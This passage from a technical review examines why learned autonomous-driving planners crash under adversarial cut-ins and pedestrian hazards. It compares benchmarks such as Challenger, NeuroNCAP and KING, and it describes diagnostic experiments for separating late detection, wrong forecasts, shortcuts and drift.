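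Gerstenecker and colleagues explain that the planner's training data contained no late cut-ins. In the demonstrations, a car that was still parked when the ego vehicle got that close had probably always stayed parked, so driving past was correct. The planner also does not receive the ego vehicle's speed as input, and it predicts normal driving even if that vehicle has already stopped to let the other car out.

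The delay comes from CARLA's trigger, but a real driver can also hesitate before pulling out. An adversary could deliberately wait until the ego vehicle has slowed and come close. Since the researchers edited only one scene, the 6-metre threshold may not hold in other scenes.

Pedestrians in CARLA have a similar trigger: they wait at the roadside until the ego vehicle is near. A planner that stops for a waiting pedestrian never gets close enough to start the crossing, so both wait forever. To prevent this, Gerstenecker and colleagues included only moving pedestrians in the planner's input. As a result, PlanT 2.0 has no information about a person standing at the curb and cannot slow down for them until they start walking.

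### Pedestrian braking at different speed limits

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested where the planner PlanT 2.0 stops for a crossing pedestrian, using the same scene with speed limits of 50, 100 and 120 km/h. The stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian as the limit rose, although it should not depend on the limit.

Their explanation is that the planner uses the speed limit as a substitute for the car's own speed. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 48 metres from 100 km/h and 69 metres from 120 km/h. Cars in the demonstrations usually drove faster where the limit was higher, so they also needed more distance to brake. The planner copies the braking trajectory that fits the limit, whatever the car's actual speed.

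This can be dangerous for a car that is already driving slowly on a fast road. The planner may stop braking, or even accelerate, to match its predicted trajectory. The experiment shows the predicted plans for one crossing and does not measure how often this happens in full drives.

Adding the car's speed to the input would address the cause, but in preliminary experiments the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit. Gerstenecker and colleagues instead suggest a separate classifier for emergency braking, which would have to recognize the hazard without reproducing the expert's whole braking trajectory.

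### Adversarial cut-ins in Challenger

PlanT 2.0 gets exact positions from the simulator, whereas *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests planners that drive from camera images. Its program takes a scene from nuScenes, picks one of the other vehicles at random and searches for a path that brings it close to the ego vehicle without touching it. It discards the scene if the adversary hits anything or if the recorded human path is no longer safe. A video generator then produces the images for six cameras.

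The resulting 156 scenes include cut-ins, sudden lane changes, tailgating and intrusions from the blind spot. In this open-loop test, the planner outputs a three-second plan at each of 6,115 moments. The table gives the percentage of plans that collide, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Original recordings | Re-rendered recordings | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
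| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 3.95 |
| VAD | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.05 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.67 |

VAD's rate rose the most, to about 27 times its ordinary level. Xu and colleagues report this as 26.1 because they count only the increase. The re-rendered recordings are a fairer baseline because they contain the same kind of artificial images as the adversarial scenes. Against that baseline, the rate was about 7 times as high for SparseDrive and 19 times as high for VAD.

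The planners also differ in how soon their plans collide. For DiffusionDrive, 0.07 percent of the adversarial plans collided within one second and 3.6 percent within three. A car that replans several times per second might correct many of the plans that collide later. VAD would have less time to do this, because 4.5 percent of its plans collided within the first second.

UniAD made wrong forecasts in two examples. In one, it predicted that an overtaking vehicle on the right would turn right, and did not yield. Xu and colleagues suspect that vehicles in the right lane usually turned right in the training data. In the other, UniAD predicted that a vehicle on the left would stay in its lane, and continued straight ahead as that vehicle cut in. Both cases fit the loss calculation above, since UniAD predicted the most common behavior.

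### Whether Challenger scores predict closed-loop safety

Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive on four kinds of generated scenes, then tested the planners on Challenger and in closed loop on NeuroNCAP, where the inserted vehicle is on a collision course. The table gives collision rates in percent, averaged over three training runs for the retrained planners.

| Scenes added to the training data | DiffusionDrive, Challenger | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | SparseDrive, Challenger | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP |
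|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 37.5 | 1.00 | 28.0 |
| Recovery from shifted positions | 0.86 | 34.7 | 0.94 | 23.8 |
| Scripted vehicles | 0.78 | 34.3 | 0.91 | 17.9 |
| Challenger-style attacks | 0.63 | 38.8 | 0.87 | 19.1 |
| Attacks on the planner itself | 1.02 | 19.2 | 0.86 | 12.2 |

Training DiffusionDrive on Challenger-style attacks gave the lowest collision rate on Challenger but the highest on NeuroNCAP. Training it on attacks designed against the planner gave the highest collision rate on Challenger of the four retrained versions, but by far the lowest on NeuroNCAP. Seyam and colleagues conclude that Challenger's open-loop scores do not track closed-loop safety on these planners.

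The evidence for SparseDrive is weaker because both tests rank its five versions in almost the same order, and the only two that change places have similar rates on both. A Challenger score can therefore match closed-loop results for one planner and be misleading for another.

The way Challenger selects its scenes probably explains the disagreement. The adversary was added after the drive was recorded, so the human driver did not react to it, and Challenger discards every scene in which the recorded path would have led to a collision. A planner can therefore avoid all collisions by following that path. Challenger-style training uses the recorded path as its target, so it rewards holding course past an aggressive vehicle, which leads to a crash on NeuroNCAP.

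### Pedestrian hazards in open-loop video

An open-loop test of pedestrian hazards has a related problem. For *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected dangerous encounters from traffic videos and trained a program to generate similar pedestrian paths. They inserted the generated pedestrians into 88 reconstructed nuScenes scenes and tested seven planners, including the four that Xu and colleagues used.

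The average score fell from 88.8 to 47.4 out of 100, mostly because route completion fell by 36.6 points. The planners still kept to the road, and the share of plans without a collision fell much less, from about 97 to 84 percent.

Liu and colleagues end a route as soon as the plan would lead to a collision within half a second. But in open loop, the car in the video follows its recorded path even if the planner has already tried to brake, so it may eventually reach a situation where no plan can avoid a collision. For example, a car travelling at 36 km/h that is 3 metres from a pedestrian will hit them within half a second even under full braking.

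A planner that would have stopped in time can therefore still lose the rest of the route. Consistent with this, six of the seven planners had route completion between 60.7 and 63.7 percent in the dangerous scenes, although their designs differ considerably. The recorded motion may have determined where many routes ended. The drop in the share of collision-free plans is better evidence that the pedestrians caused trouble, but it includes the same late moments. The study does not report how many of the 88 hazards a reference driver could avoid.

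### Pedestrians who emerge from behind a vehicle

A closed-loop test avoids this problem, because early braking keeps the car away from the pedestrian. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) inserts a vehicle into reconstructed nuScenes scenes and has a pedestrian walk out from behind it. At the planned approach speed, the car would reach the pedestrian 1.1 to 2 seconds after the pedestrian becomes visible. Each scene has a control version with the same vehicle but no pedestrian.

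The researchers tested AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which build on vision-language models, and LAW, which does not. The planners updated their plans every half-second. The researchers then retrained them on expert driving in similar scenes, first in open loop and then in closed loop. The table gives percentages of 163 test scenes. A safe passage means the car got past the crossing point without a collision or another event that ends the run.

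| Planner | Version | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6 | 59.5 |
| | After open-loop training | 74.9 | 22.7 |
| | After closed-loop training | 12.3 | 78.5 |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6 | 15.3 |
| | After open-loop training | 9.8 | 42.9 |
| | After closed-loop training | 4.9 | 85.9 |
| LAW | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | After open-loop training | 0.0 | 22.7 |
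| | After closed-loop training | 1.8 | 42.3 |

The original version of LAW hit nobody because it hardly moved. Its progress was 4 percent with or without a pedestrian, so its lack of collisions doesn't show how well it reacts.

AutoVLA is another example of how misleading open-loop results can be. Open-loop training raised the share of critical moments in which its plan avoided the pedestrian from 26 to 58 percent, but it also more than doubled the model's collision rate in closed loop.

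Luo and colleagues also measured, in open loop, when the planners slowed down. One score measures whether the plan slows on the approach to the parked vehicle, before the pedestrian is visible. A second measures any additional braking after the pedestrian has appeared, by comparing the plans with and without the pedestrian. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Version | Slowing beforehand | Braking after the pedestrian appears |
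|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| | After open-loop training | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | After open-loop training | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Both planners learned to approach the parked vehicle more slowly, but the pedestrian still had little effect on their plans. The training data may have encouraged this, because the expert slowed for the parked vehicle in every scene, including the controls, but braked further only when a pedestrian appeared. A planner could therefore match much of the expert's behavior by reacting to the vehicle alone.

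A planner can overdo the sensible practice of slowing down near a parked vehicle. When the researchers left the control scenes out of ReCogDrive's training, it drove slowly everywhere. This made it look safer, as the share of critical moments without a predicted collision rose from 75 to 94 percent. But its progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22, and its braking score after a pedestrian appeared fell from 0.17 to 0.04.

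### The same hazard on a test track

Luo and colleagues then let ReCogDrive control the speed of a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original version completed one of five runs without the safety driver braking. It completed four after open-loop training and two after closed-loop training. With so few runs, even the difference between one and four could be due to chance. If those two versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in five such comparisons.

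The original version was driving at about 4 m/s when the dummy appeared, 1.9 seconds before the crossing point, or about 7.6 metres away at constant speed. Even after a one-second delay, the car could have stopped by braking at only 2.2 m/s². The typical run therefore left enough time to stop, but the car either responded too late or braked too weakly, and slowed by only about 1 m/s.

The version with open-loop training was driving at 2.9 m/s when the dummy appeared and had 3.6 seconds left. It slowed by another 1.7 m/s but did not stop either. Most of its advantage came from the slower approach, as in the simulation.

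When Luo and colleagues ran the original version on camera recordings from the track, it scored 0.51 for braking after the dummy appeared, compared with 0.05 in the simulation's rendered scenes. The two scores are not directly comparable because the track runs were slower and the dummy looked different. But the low score in simulation may partly reflect how the model handles rendered pedestrians.

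### Separating late detection from late braking

The braking scores do not show whether a planner detected the pedestrian. A planner whose plan is the same with and without a pedestrian may have missed the pedestrian or detected them and driven on. Researchers can tell which happened only by controlling what the car can detect.

Li and colleagues used 72 short CARLA scenes, including 40 in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. They ran each scene normally and then with every pedestrian removed from the ego vehicle's camera and lidar data. A roadside unit still detected the pedestrians and could report them to the vehicle.

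With its sensors intact and the roadside reports available, the planner with the selector collided in 17 scenes, 11 of which involved a pedestrian stepping out. Nine of these 11 collisions occurred in the 18 scenes where the pedestrian entered the lane about one second after becoming visible, which was too little time for the car to stop from its approach speed. In the other 22 scenes with a pedestrian stepping out, the planner collided only twice.

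With the pedestrians removed from the sensor data, the planner collided in 50 scenes on its own and in 51 with the selector but no roadside reports. Adding the reports reduced the number to 19, almost as low as with intact sensors. Missing information caused most of the additional collisions, and the planner had suitable responses available once the selector received reports of the pedestrian.

A policy that receives information about a pedestrian can still collide if it has not learned to use that information. CoDriving, a policy trained by imitation to combine its own sensor data with data from a roadside unit, collided in 19 scenes with intact sensors and in 32 when the pedestrians were missing from its own sensor data. Li and colleagues examined 7,158 cases of expert braking in the V2Xverse training data. In 97.7 percent of them, the ego vehicle could detect the cause itself. The expert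 never braked for a pedestrian or other road user ahead that only the roadside unit could detect.

The roadside unit also gives a rough idea of how late onboard detection can be. On the V2Xverse routes, a road user known only from the roadside reports made the planner's choice too risky in 303 episodes. In 73 percent of them, the car's own detections confirmed the conflict within six seconds, typically after 1.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in 1.4 seconds. These episodes all began with a road user the car had not detected, so they do not show how late detection is on average.

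Forecasting can add further delay after detection. In addition to using the learned forecasts, the selector assumes a walking pedestrian will keep their current speed and direction. Without this rule, collisions in the scenes with removed pedestrians rose from 19 to 26. The learned forecasts alone evidently missed some crossings that simple extrapolation would have predicted.

### Animals crossing the road

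Fail2Drive provides a clearer example of failed detection by replacing the pedestrian in a familiar CARLA scenario with one of 17 animals. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to detect and react to animals with long, humanlike legs, such as deer and zebras. Both models often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD placed its pedestrian box around an animal's legs.

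The policies had apparently learned to brake for upright shapes rather than for anything that moves into the lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe these failures but do not score them separately, so the drop for animals could be larger than the small average drop for the whole category.

Another scenario keeps the pedestrian but changes the object they emerge from behind. It tests whether a policy slows down for any obstacle that could hide a person or only for the objects CARLA normally uses. This scenario has no separate score either, although one would help answer that question.

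### Weak braking without imitation

Planners that do not imitate an expert can also brake too weakly. Kim, Han and colleagues (*SafePlanner*, 2026) tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses programmed rules and optimization. In 20,635 simulated cases, they found 20 collisions with vehicles that cut in and two with stopped vehicles, not counting collisions during swerves and lane changes around obstacles.

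In one case, Apollo reliably detected a stopped car from about 20 metres away. At its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², it needed about 6.5 metres to stop, which implies a speed of 32 km/h. It could have waited about 1.5 seconds before braking and still stopped in time. It hit the car because its path optimization, which prioritizes a comfortable ride, prevented full braking. A cloned policy that has averaged hard braking with uneventful driving could also brake too gently and hit the car.

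## How to tell which cause lies behind a failure

A collision record usually can't show whether late detection, a wrong forecast, weak braking, drift from the lane or a shortcut caused the crash. Researchers can separate many of these causes by repeating the scene with one thing changed.

### Repeating a crash with one change

Before diagnosing a crash, researchers have to confirm that the scene is solvable. They also have to confirm that the crash recurs when the scene is rerun unchanged several times, because some planners include random steps.

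Researchers can test perception by replacing the policy's detections with the simulator's true object positions. If the policy then avoids the crash, the cause was probably a missed, late or misplaced detection. If it still crashes, the fault is in the forecast, the plan or the controller. In a scripted scene, the simulator can also give the policy the other vehicle's future path. If the policy crashes with only the true positions but drives safely when it also has the true future path, its forecast was wrong.

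This replacement is easy when a planner takes in a list of objects. Camera-based planners pass learned features to their planning layers, so Seyam and colleagues trained a small network to translate true positions into such features for their stand-ins. The stand-ins' plans differed from the real planners' by 0.62 metres for SparseDrive and 0.64 metres for DiffusionDrive, about as much as the real planners' plans differed from the human driver's path. If a single crash disappears, the translation could therefore be the reason, so the test needs many crashes to be informative.

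To test for a shortcut, researchers change the suspected cue and hold everything else fixed, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did when they rotated PlanT 2.0's ego vehicle. If the policy's plan changes even though the safe action has not, the policy relies on the cue. To find out whether relying on it caused the crash, researchers also have to run the edited scene to the end. An unchanged plan does not rule out a shortcut, because the policy may get the same information elsewhere. For example, a policy without a speed reading could still infer its speed from past images.

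Two further runs separate the ego vehicle's drift from the effect of unfamiliar traffic. The first removes the adversary and starts the ego vehicle in the state it was in shortly before the crash. If it still leaves the road or hits something, drift is enough to explain the failure. The second keeps the adversary but starts the ego vehicle exactly where an expert would have been. If the crash recurs, drift was not necessary for it.

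Zeng and colleagues compared driving with and without an adversary on a large scale by running each planner on both the edited scenes, which included an attacker, and the unedited ones. No failure in an unedited scene involved the vehicle that served as the attacker in the edited version. Almost all the additional failures in the edited scenes were at-fault collisions with that vehicle, so the starting state alone does not explain them.

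Varying the adversary's timing shows how general a weakness is. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tested cut-ins on a grid of seven distances and six speeds, with 15 scenes for each combination. A crash at only one point on such a grid probably depends on a coincidence of positions, whereas a policy that crashes across a whole region has a broader weakness.

The shape of the failure region can also suggest a cause. A policy is reacting late if it always brakes a fixed time after the cut-in and crashes only when too little room remains. If it abruptly stops braking below a certain distance, as PlanT 2.0 did 6 metres from a parked car, it has more likely learned a rule tied to distance.

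Retraining the network on the same data with a different random seed shows whether a crash is specific to one set of weights. If most of the retrained copies crash, the cause lies in the data or the design. Retraining with added data can then test a particular explanation, such as a lack of cut-ins in the original data. But added data can reduce crashes without removing their cause. For example, a policy that learns to keep a longer gap will crash less often even if its detections are still late.

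### An invented cut-in crash

In an invented case, an ego vehicle drives at 12 m/s, slightly left of its lane centre, when a car moving at 7 m/s cuts in 14 metres ahead. The policy starts to brake 1.8 seconds later, at 1.5 m/s², and hits the car at a relative speed of about 3 m/s. Braking at the same rate after 0.6 seconds would have avoided the collision, so the scene is solvable.

| Change | Invented result | Implication |
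|---|---|---|
| True positions | Brakes after 1.6 s and still crashes | Late detection cost 0.2 s but did not decide the outcome |
| True positions, car labelled as an emergency vehicle | Brakes after 0.6 s and does not crash | The delay depends on the type of vehicle |
| Same starting state, no cut-in | Returns to the lane centre | Drift alone does not cause a failure |
| Same cut-in, ego vehicle on the lane centre | Crashes | Drift was not necessary |
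| Cut-ins at gaps of 12 to 20 m | Crashes at every gap up to 17 m | The crash is not a coincidence of timing |
| Five copies with new random seeds | Four crash | The data or the design is at fault |
| Five copies with added cut-ins by ordinary cars | One crashes | The training data probably lacked such examples |

The policy has apparently learned to associate sudden cut-ins only with emergency vehicles. The tests do not show whether the cause is a shortcut or a lack of data. The policy relies on a misleading cue, but it could learn to do so only because the data contained too few ordinary cars that cut in. With five copies in each group, the difference between four crashes and one could also be due to chance, so a real study would need more copies.

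If the label had made no difference, the most likely causes would have been a wrong forecast and a loss that averaged away the braking. Giving the policy the car's true future path would help distinguish them.

### How many of KING's crashes depend on one set of weights

KING fits each attack to one policy, so some of its crashes may depend on details of that policy's weights. Retraining the policy gives a rough idea of how many do. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 scenes in which AIM-BEV crashed and the expert did not, and held out a fifth of them. They trained AIM-BEV further on different data and tested each version on the held-out scenes, with the attacks unchanged, and on the 82 hand-made junction routes. The table gives collision rates in percent.

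| Data for further training | Held-out attacks | Hand-made routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary traffic | 57.1 | 19.5 |
| Attack scenes | 28.6 | 6.1 |
| Both | 28.6 | 8.1 |

The collision rate starts at 100 percent because the researchers kept only scenes in which this policy had crashed. Further training on ordinary traffic, with no attacks in the data, removed 43 percent of these crashes. But the collision rate rose slightly on the hand-made routes, which no search had tailored to this policy, so the training did not make the policy better at avoiding collisions in general. The policy had probably changed its speed or path just enough to miss adversaries that repeat fixed movements.

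The attack scenes lowered both rates and brought the policy close to the expert's 3.7 percent on the hand-made routes. This is better evidence of a lasting weakness, because the improvement carried over to traffic KING had not generated.

In KING's original test, the policy crashed in 63 of 80 scenes, and the expert could avoid about 48 of these crashes. If the same proportions applied there, further ordinary training would remove about 21 of the 48 and leave 27. The raw attack rate would then be 79 percent, but only about a third of the scenes would show a lasting, avoidable weakness. This estimate is rough, because with only about 60 held-out scenes, chance could move the 57 percent by some 13 points in either direction. The further training also started from the attacked weights, and a copy trained from scratch might escape more of the attacks.

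A policy that escapes old attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained policies by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and then searched for new attacks against each one. A policy trained in recorded traffic crashed in 43.3 percent of the new attacks, compared with 28.2 percent for one trained against attacks that adapted to it throughout training. *KING*'s held-out scenes stayed fixed, so its figure of 28.6 percent does not show how often a new search would succeed against the retrained policy.

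### Recovery data compared with targeted attacks

The retraining experiments by Seyam and colleagues help separate a planner's own drift from its lack of experience with dangerous traffic. Their recovery data placed the ego vehicle off its recorded path and used a matching human trajectory as the way back, without adding an adversary. Their targeted data used the attacks on each planner, labeled with a safe escape. Each set had 50 scenes, and both were used with the same training procedure.

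On NeuroNCAP, training on recovery data lowered the collision rate by 4.2 points for SparseDrive and 2.8 points for DiffusionDrive, while training on targeted attacks lowered it by 15.8 and 18.3 points. DiffusionDrive's 2.8-point drop may be due to chance, because it is smaller than the standard deviation between its training runs, 3.7 points. If drift had caused most of the crashes, practice in returning to the path should have helped more, so the results point to interactions missing from the training data more than to drift.

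The test's design favors this result because the collision comes after about four seconds, which leaves little time for drift to build up. Recovery data could matter more on long drives or after a disturbance, as it did when Gao and colleagues pushed a car off its path at junctions. Fifty scenes may also be too few to teach recovery, since SimScale, the method that inspired this data, used 147,000.

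The labels also differ. Recovery labels lead back to normal driving, while the escapes show the planner how to brake, swerve or accelerate past another vehicle. To measure the effect of the label alone, the researchers retrained DiffusionDrive on one set of scripted attacks with three different labels:

| Label for the scripted attacks | Collision rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Path from a generator trained on recorded driving | 34.3 |
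| Maximum braking in every scene | 33.1 |
| Computed escape | 30.8 |

Retraining on targeted attacks with computed escapes lowered the rate from 37.5 percent to 19.2 percent. Scripted attacks with the same kind of label account for 6.7 points of that 18.3-point reduction. The choice of attack accounts for the other 11.6 points, so in this comparison it matters more than the label, though both matter.

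More cautious driving could also have lowered the collision rate. Maximum braking did almost as well as the computed escapes, because stopping usually prevents a collision when there is only one other vehicle. But retraining on the targeted attacks raised the planners' average displacement error on ordinary recordings by at most 0.06 metres. This suggests that the planners did not simply drive more slowly everywhere, although open-loop error is only weak evidence of that.

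### Shared and planner-specific failures

Seyam and colleagues also retrained each planner on the attacks against the other to see whether the two fail in the same situations. The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP in percent.

| Attacks added to the training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Attacks on SparseDrive | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| Attacks on DiffusionDrive | 15.7 | 19.2 |

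SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points when it trained on attacks against itself and by 12.3 points, or 78 percent as much, when it trained on attacks against DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points when it trained on attacks against itself, but by only 6.7 points, or 37 percent as much, when it trained on attacks against SparseDrive. Each planner scored better in every run with attacks against itself than in any run with attacks against the other planner.

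The part of the improvement that transfers between the planners suggests that they share a weakness, possibly because both learned from nuScenes, which has few dangerous encounters. The rest of the improvement depends on matching the attacks to the planner. Attacks against SparseDrive helped DiffusionDrive no more than scripted attacks with computed escapes did, and both led to a collision rate of 30.8 percent.

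The difference in transfer may come from the types of attack in the two sets as well as from the planners they targeted. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive were more varied. DiffusionDrive might have improved just as much with cut-ins that weren't generated against any particular planner. Repeating the experiment with the same mix of attack types in both sets would test this, and adding a third planner would show whether the pattern is general.

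### Auditing which road users a planner relies on

Retraining does not show what a planner was reacting to. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, investigate this in a finished planner by removing one detected road user at a time from its internal list and measuring how far the plan moves. A large movement is not a fault in itself, because a planner should react to the car ahead. The program therefore also estimates, from physics and geometry, whether the road user could matter:

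ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, and π measures how far the road user's expected path overlaps the ego vehicle's corridor. The value τ rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and ω is a weight for the type of road user. The program then calculates a score for suspicious reliance:

PCR = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

I is the road user's influence on the plan divided by the largest influence in the scene. σ measures how much this influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight of σ. The program flags road users that score above 0.5, unless their ρ is 0.6 or higher. For example, a parked car beside the road with I = 0.8, ρ = 0.05 and σ = 0 scores 0.76, so the program flags it. It would not flag a car directly ahead with the same influence and ρ = 0.8.

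The physical estimate is meant to separate causes from correlations, which recordings alone cannot do.

Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on 400 synthetic scenes with a simple stand-in for a planner. The stand-in braked for real hazards but also for mailboxes and, in sunny scenes, for billboards, so the researchers knew which reactions were wrong. CADET found 89 percent of the wrong reactions, and 95 percent of its flags were correct, giving an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two values) of 0.92. Flagging by influence alone found 92 percent, but only 34 percent of its flags were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.50.

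They then audited SparseDrive on 81 recorded frames from nuScenes. Removing a physically relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6 percent on average, about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. But removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8 percent on average, about as much as removing a relevant one.

That last comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame contained roughly 40 irrelevant road users, and the largest of 40 small effects can be far above their mean. The score divides each road user's influence by the largest in the scene, so at least one road user always scores 1, even if none matters much. The average of 1.63 flags per frame therefore doesn't measure how serious SparseDrive's reliance was.

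Removing the flagged road users raised the average open-loop error only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that displacement error does not capture changes in causal reliance. The small increase could also mean that relying on the flagged road users did little harm. Only closed-loop tests could show which explanation is right, and the study did not include any.

The audit also depends on its definition of relevance. A careful planner may slow beside a parked van because a pedestrian could step out, but the van has a low ρ, so the program can treat this caution as a fault. Guo and colleagues report that the program occasionally flags a slow, distant car that is about to cut in. Because ρ includes the detector's confidence, a real hazard appears less relevant when the detector is uncertain about it.

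The audit misses other faults too. It never flags a vehicle with a high ρ, however much the planner relies on it, so it cannot expose a policy that copies the vehicle ahead. It removes only other road users, so it does not test reliance on the ego vehicle's own speed or heading, the cues behind the inertia problem and PlanT 2.0's rotation shortcut. The synthetic test reveals little about these limits because irrelevant objects in its scenes are defined by geometry, much as they are by ρ.

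Guo and colleagues identified a similar circularity in one of their stability measures. If a method removes every object with a low ρ and the test then removes the same objects, the plan cannot change, and the method gets a perfect score of 1.00. In the synthetic scenes, they therefore tested stability by inserting a new irrelevant object. By this measure, removing the flagged objects raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97. SparseDrive's improvement, from 0.887 to 0.896, was still calculated with the circular measure, because recorded frames have no labels for irrelevant objects.

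### Rule-based planners under attack

Imitation may make these failures more common, but planners that don't use it also fail under attack. Zeng and colleagues ran a reactive planner with no learned parts on their CommonRoad scenes. Its failure rate rose from 1 percent on the unedited scenes to 8 percent on the attacks, an increase of 7 points (95 percent interval 2 to 12). The increase was 10 points (3 to 18) for Diffusion Planner and 15 points (5 to 25) for Flow Planner.

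The learned planners did worse than the reactive planner, but the intervals overlap, and the reactive planner ran in a different simulation framework. Seven of the reactive planner's eight failures were at-fault collisions with the attacker, which it would have avoided by braking in time.

Stronger attacks caused many more crashes. In 100 scenes from real traffic, Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. IDM crashed in 34 percent of the original scenes and 86 percent of the attacks. A policy trained by reinforcement learning went from 14 to 69 percent. The study did not test an imitation policy or report how many attacks were avoidable, so these rates show that both systems are vulnerable but do not rank training methods.

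A planner's caution can affect how often it crashes as much as its method does. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) tested IDM and two other rule-based planners in the scenes it generated. All three crashed, but IDM crashed less often because it treated the attacker as a vehicle to follow and braked early.

Planners built in similar ways can also respond differently to attack. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) attacked two diffusion-based planners in 25 scenes with combined cut-ins and braking. The planner that drove better in ordinary traffic lost more of its score under attack. Comparing one imitation planner with one rule-based planner is therefore weak evidence about imitation in general.

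### Imitation and reinforcement learning in matched tests

A fairer comparison keeps the network and the scenarios the same and changes only the training method. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this in simulated highway scenarios with cut-ins, braking and merging. All networks received true positions and chose from the same kind of candidate trajectories. The imitation policy copied an autopilot, while the others used reinforcement learning. TRAVL, the paper's own method, also learns from the estimated outcomes of trajectories the car did not take. The table gives percentages of 256 test scenarios.

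| Training method | Passed | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 61.7 | 26.1 |
| PPO | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| A3C | 36.2 | 13.7 |
| Simplified Rainbow | 81.4 | 4.8 |
| TRAVL | 86.5 | 2.6 |

The imitation policy had ten times as many collisions as TRAVL, even though it had trained on the same types of scenario, so missing interactions cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to covariate shift, which fits the result, but they do not report how often the autopilot itself crashed.

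Reinforcement learning alone was not enough. PPO crashed almost as often as imitation and passed fewer than half as many scenarios. When the networks output steering and throttle directly instead of choosing a trajectory, the simplified version of Rainbow crashed in 27.0 percent of scenarios, compared with 17.7 percent for imitation.

Crash rates also depended on the traffic used in training. TRAVL crashed in 17.7 percent of the test scenarios after training in ordinary flowing traffic and in 2.6 percent after training on the targeted scenarios. For simplified Rainbow, the rates were 22.8 and 4.8 percent. Without practice in difficult interactions, both methods lost most of their advantage over imitation. Varying the behavior of other vehicles also helped more than varying the roads. TRAVL crashed in 2.2 percent of scenarios when only behavior had varied in training and in 7.0 percent when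 only the roads had.

Combining the two approaches can work better than using either alone. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco to train a policy to maximize

expected total reward + λ × expected log π(a | s)

The second term favours a policy π that gives a high probability to the recorded action a in state s, and λ sets the term's weight. The reward penalizes the policy for coming within a metre of another road user or the road edge. Both terms guide the policy in states covered by the recordings, but in other states it depends mainly on the reward.

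One study tested a policy trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning on the 1 percent of scenes that a separate model rated most likely to lead to a collision or near miss. The combined policy collided or left the road 38 percent less often than imitation alone and 40 percent less often than reinforcement learning alone, so neither method was clearly better than the other on its own. Imitation trained in closed loop, which should limit drift, also did much worse as the scenes became harder, so drift was probably not the only problem. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so these results concern difficult ordinary traffic, not adversarial attacks.

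Adding a reward can also make a planner worse. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuning a diffusion-based planner on a reward raised its collision rate across 42 scripted cut-ins from 17.0 to 39.8 percent. Another version that changed the planner less collided in 27.4 percent. When the vehicle ahead slowed down, all four models each collided in 48 to 67 percent of cases. The test edits one road user in the planner's input and detects collisions using a simple circular outline, so its rates can be used to compare these models but not to estimate how often they would crash on the road.
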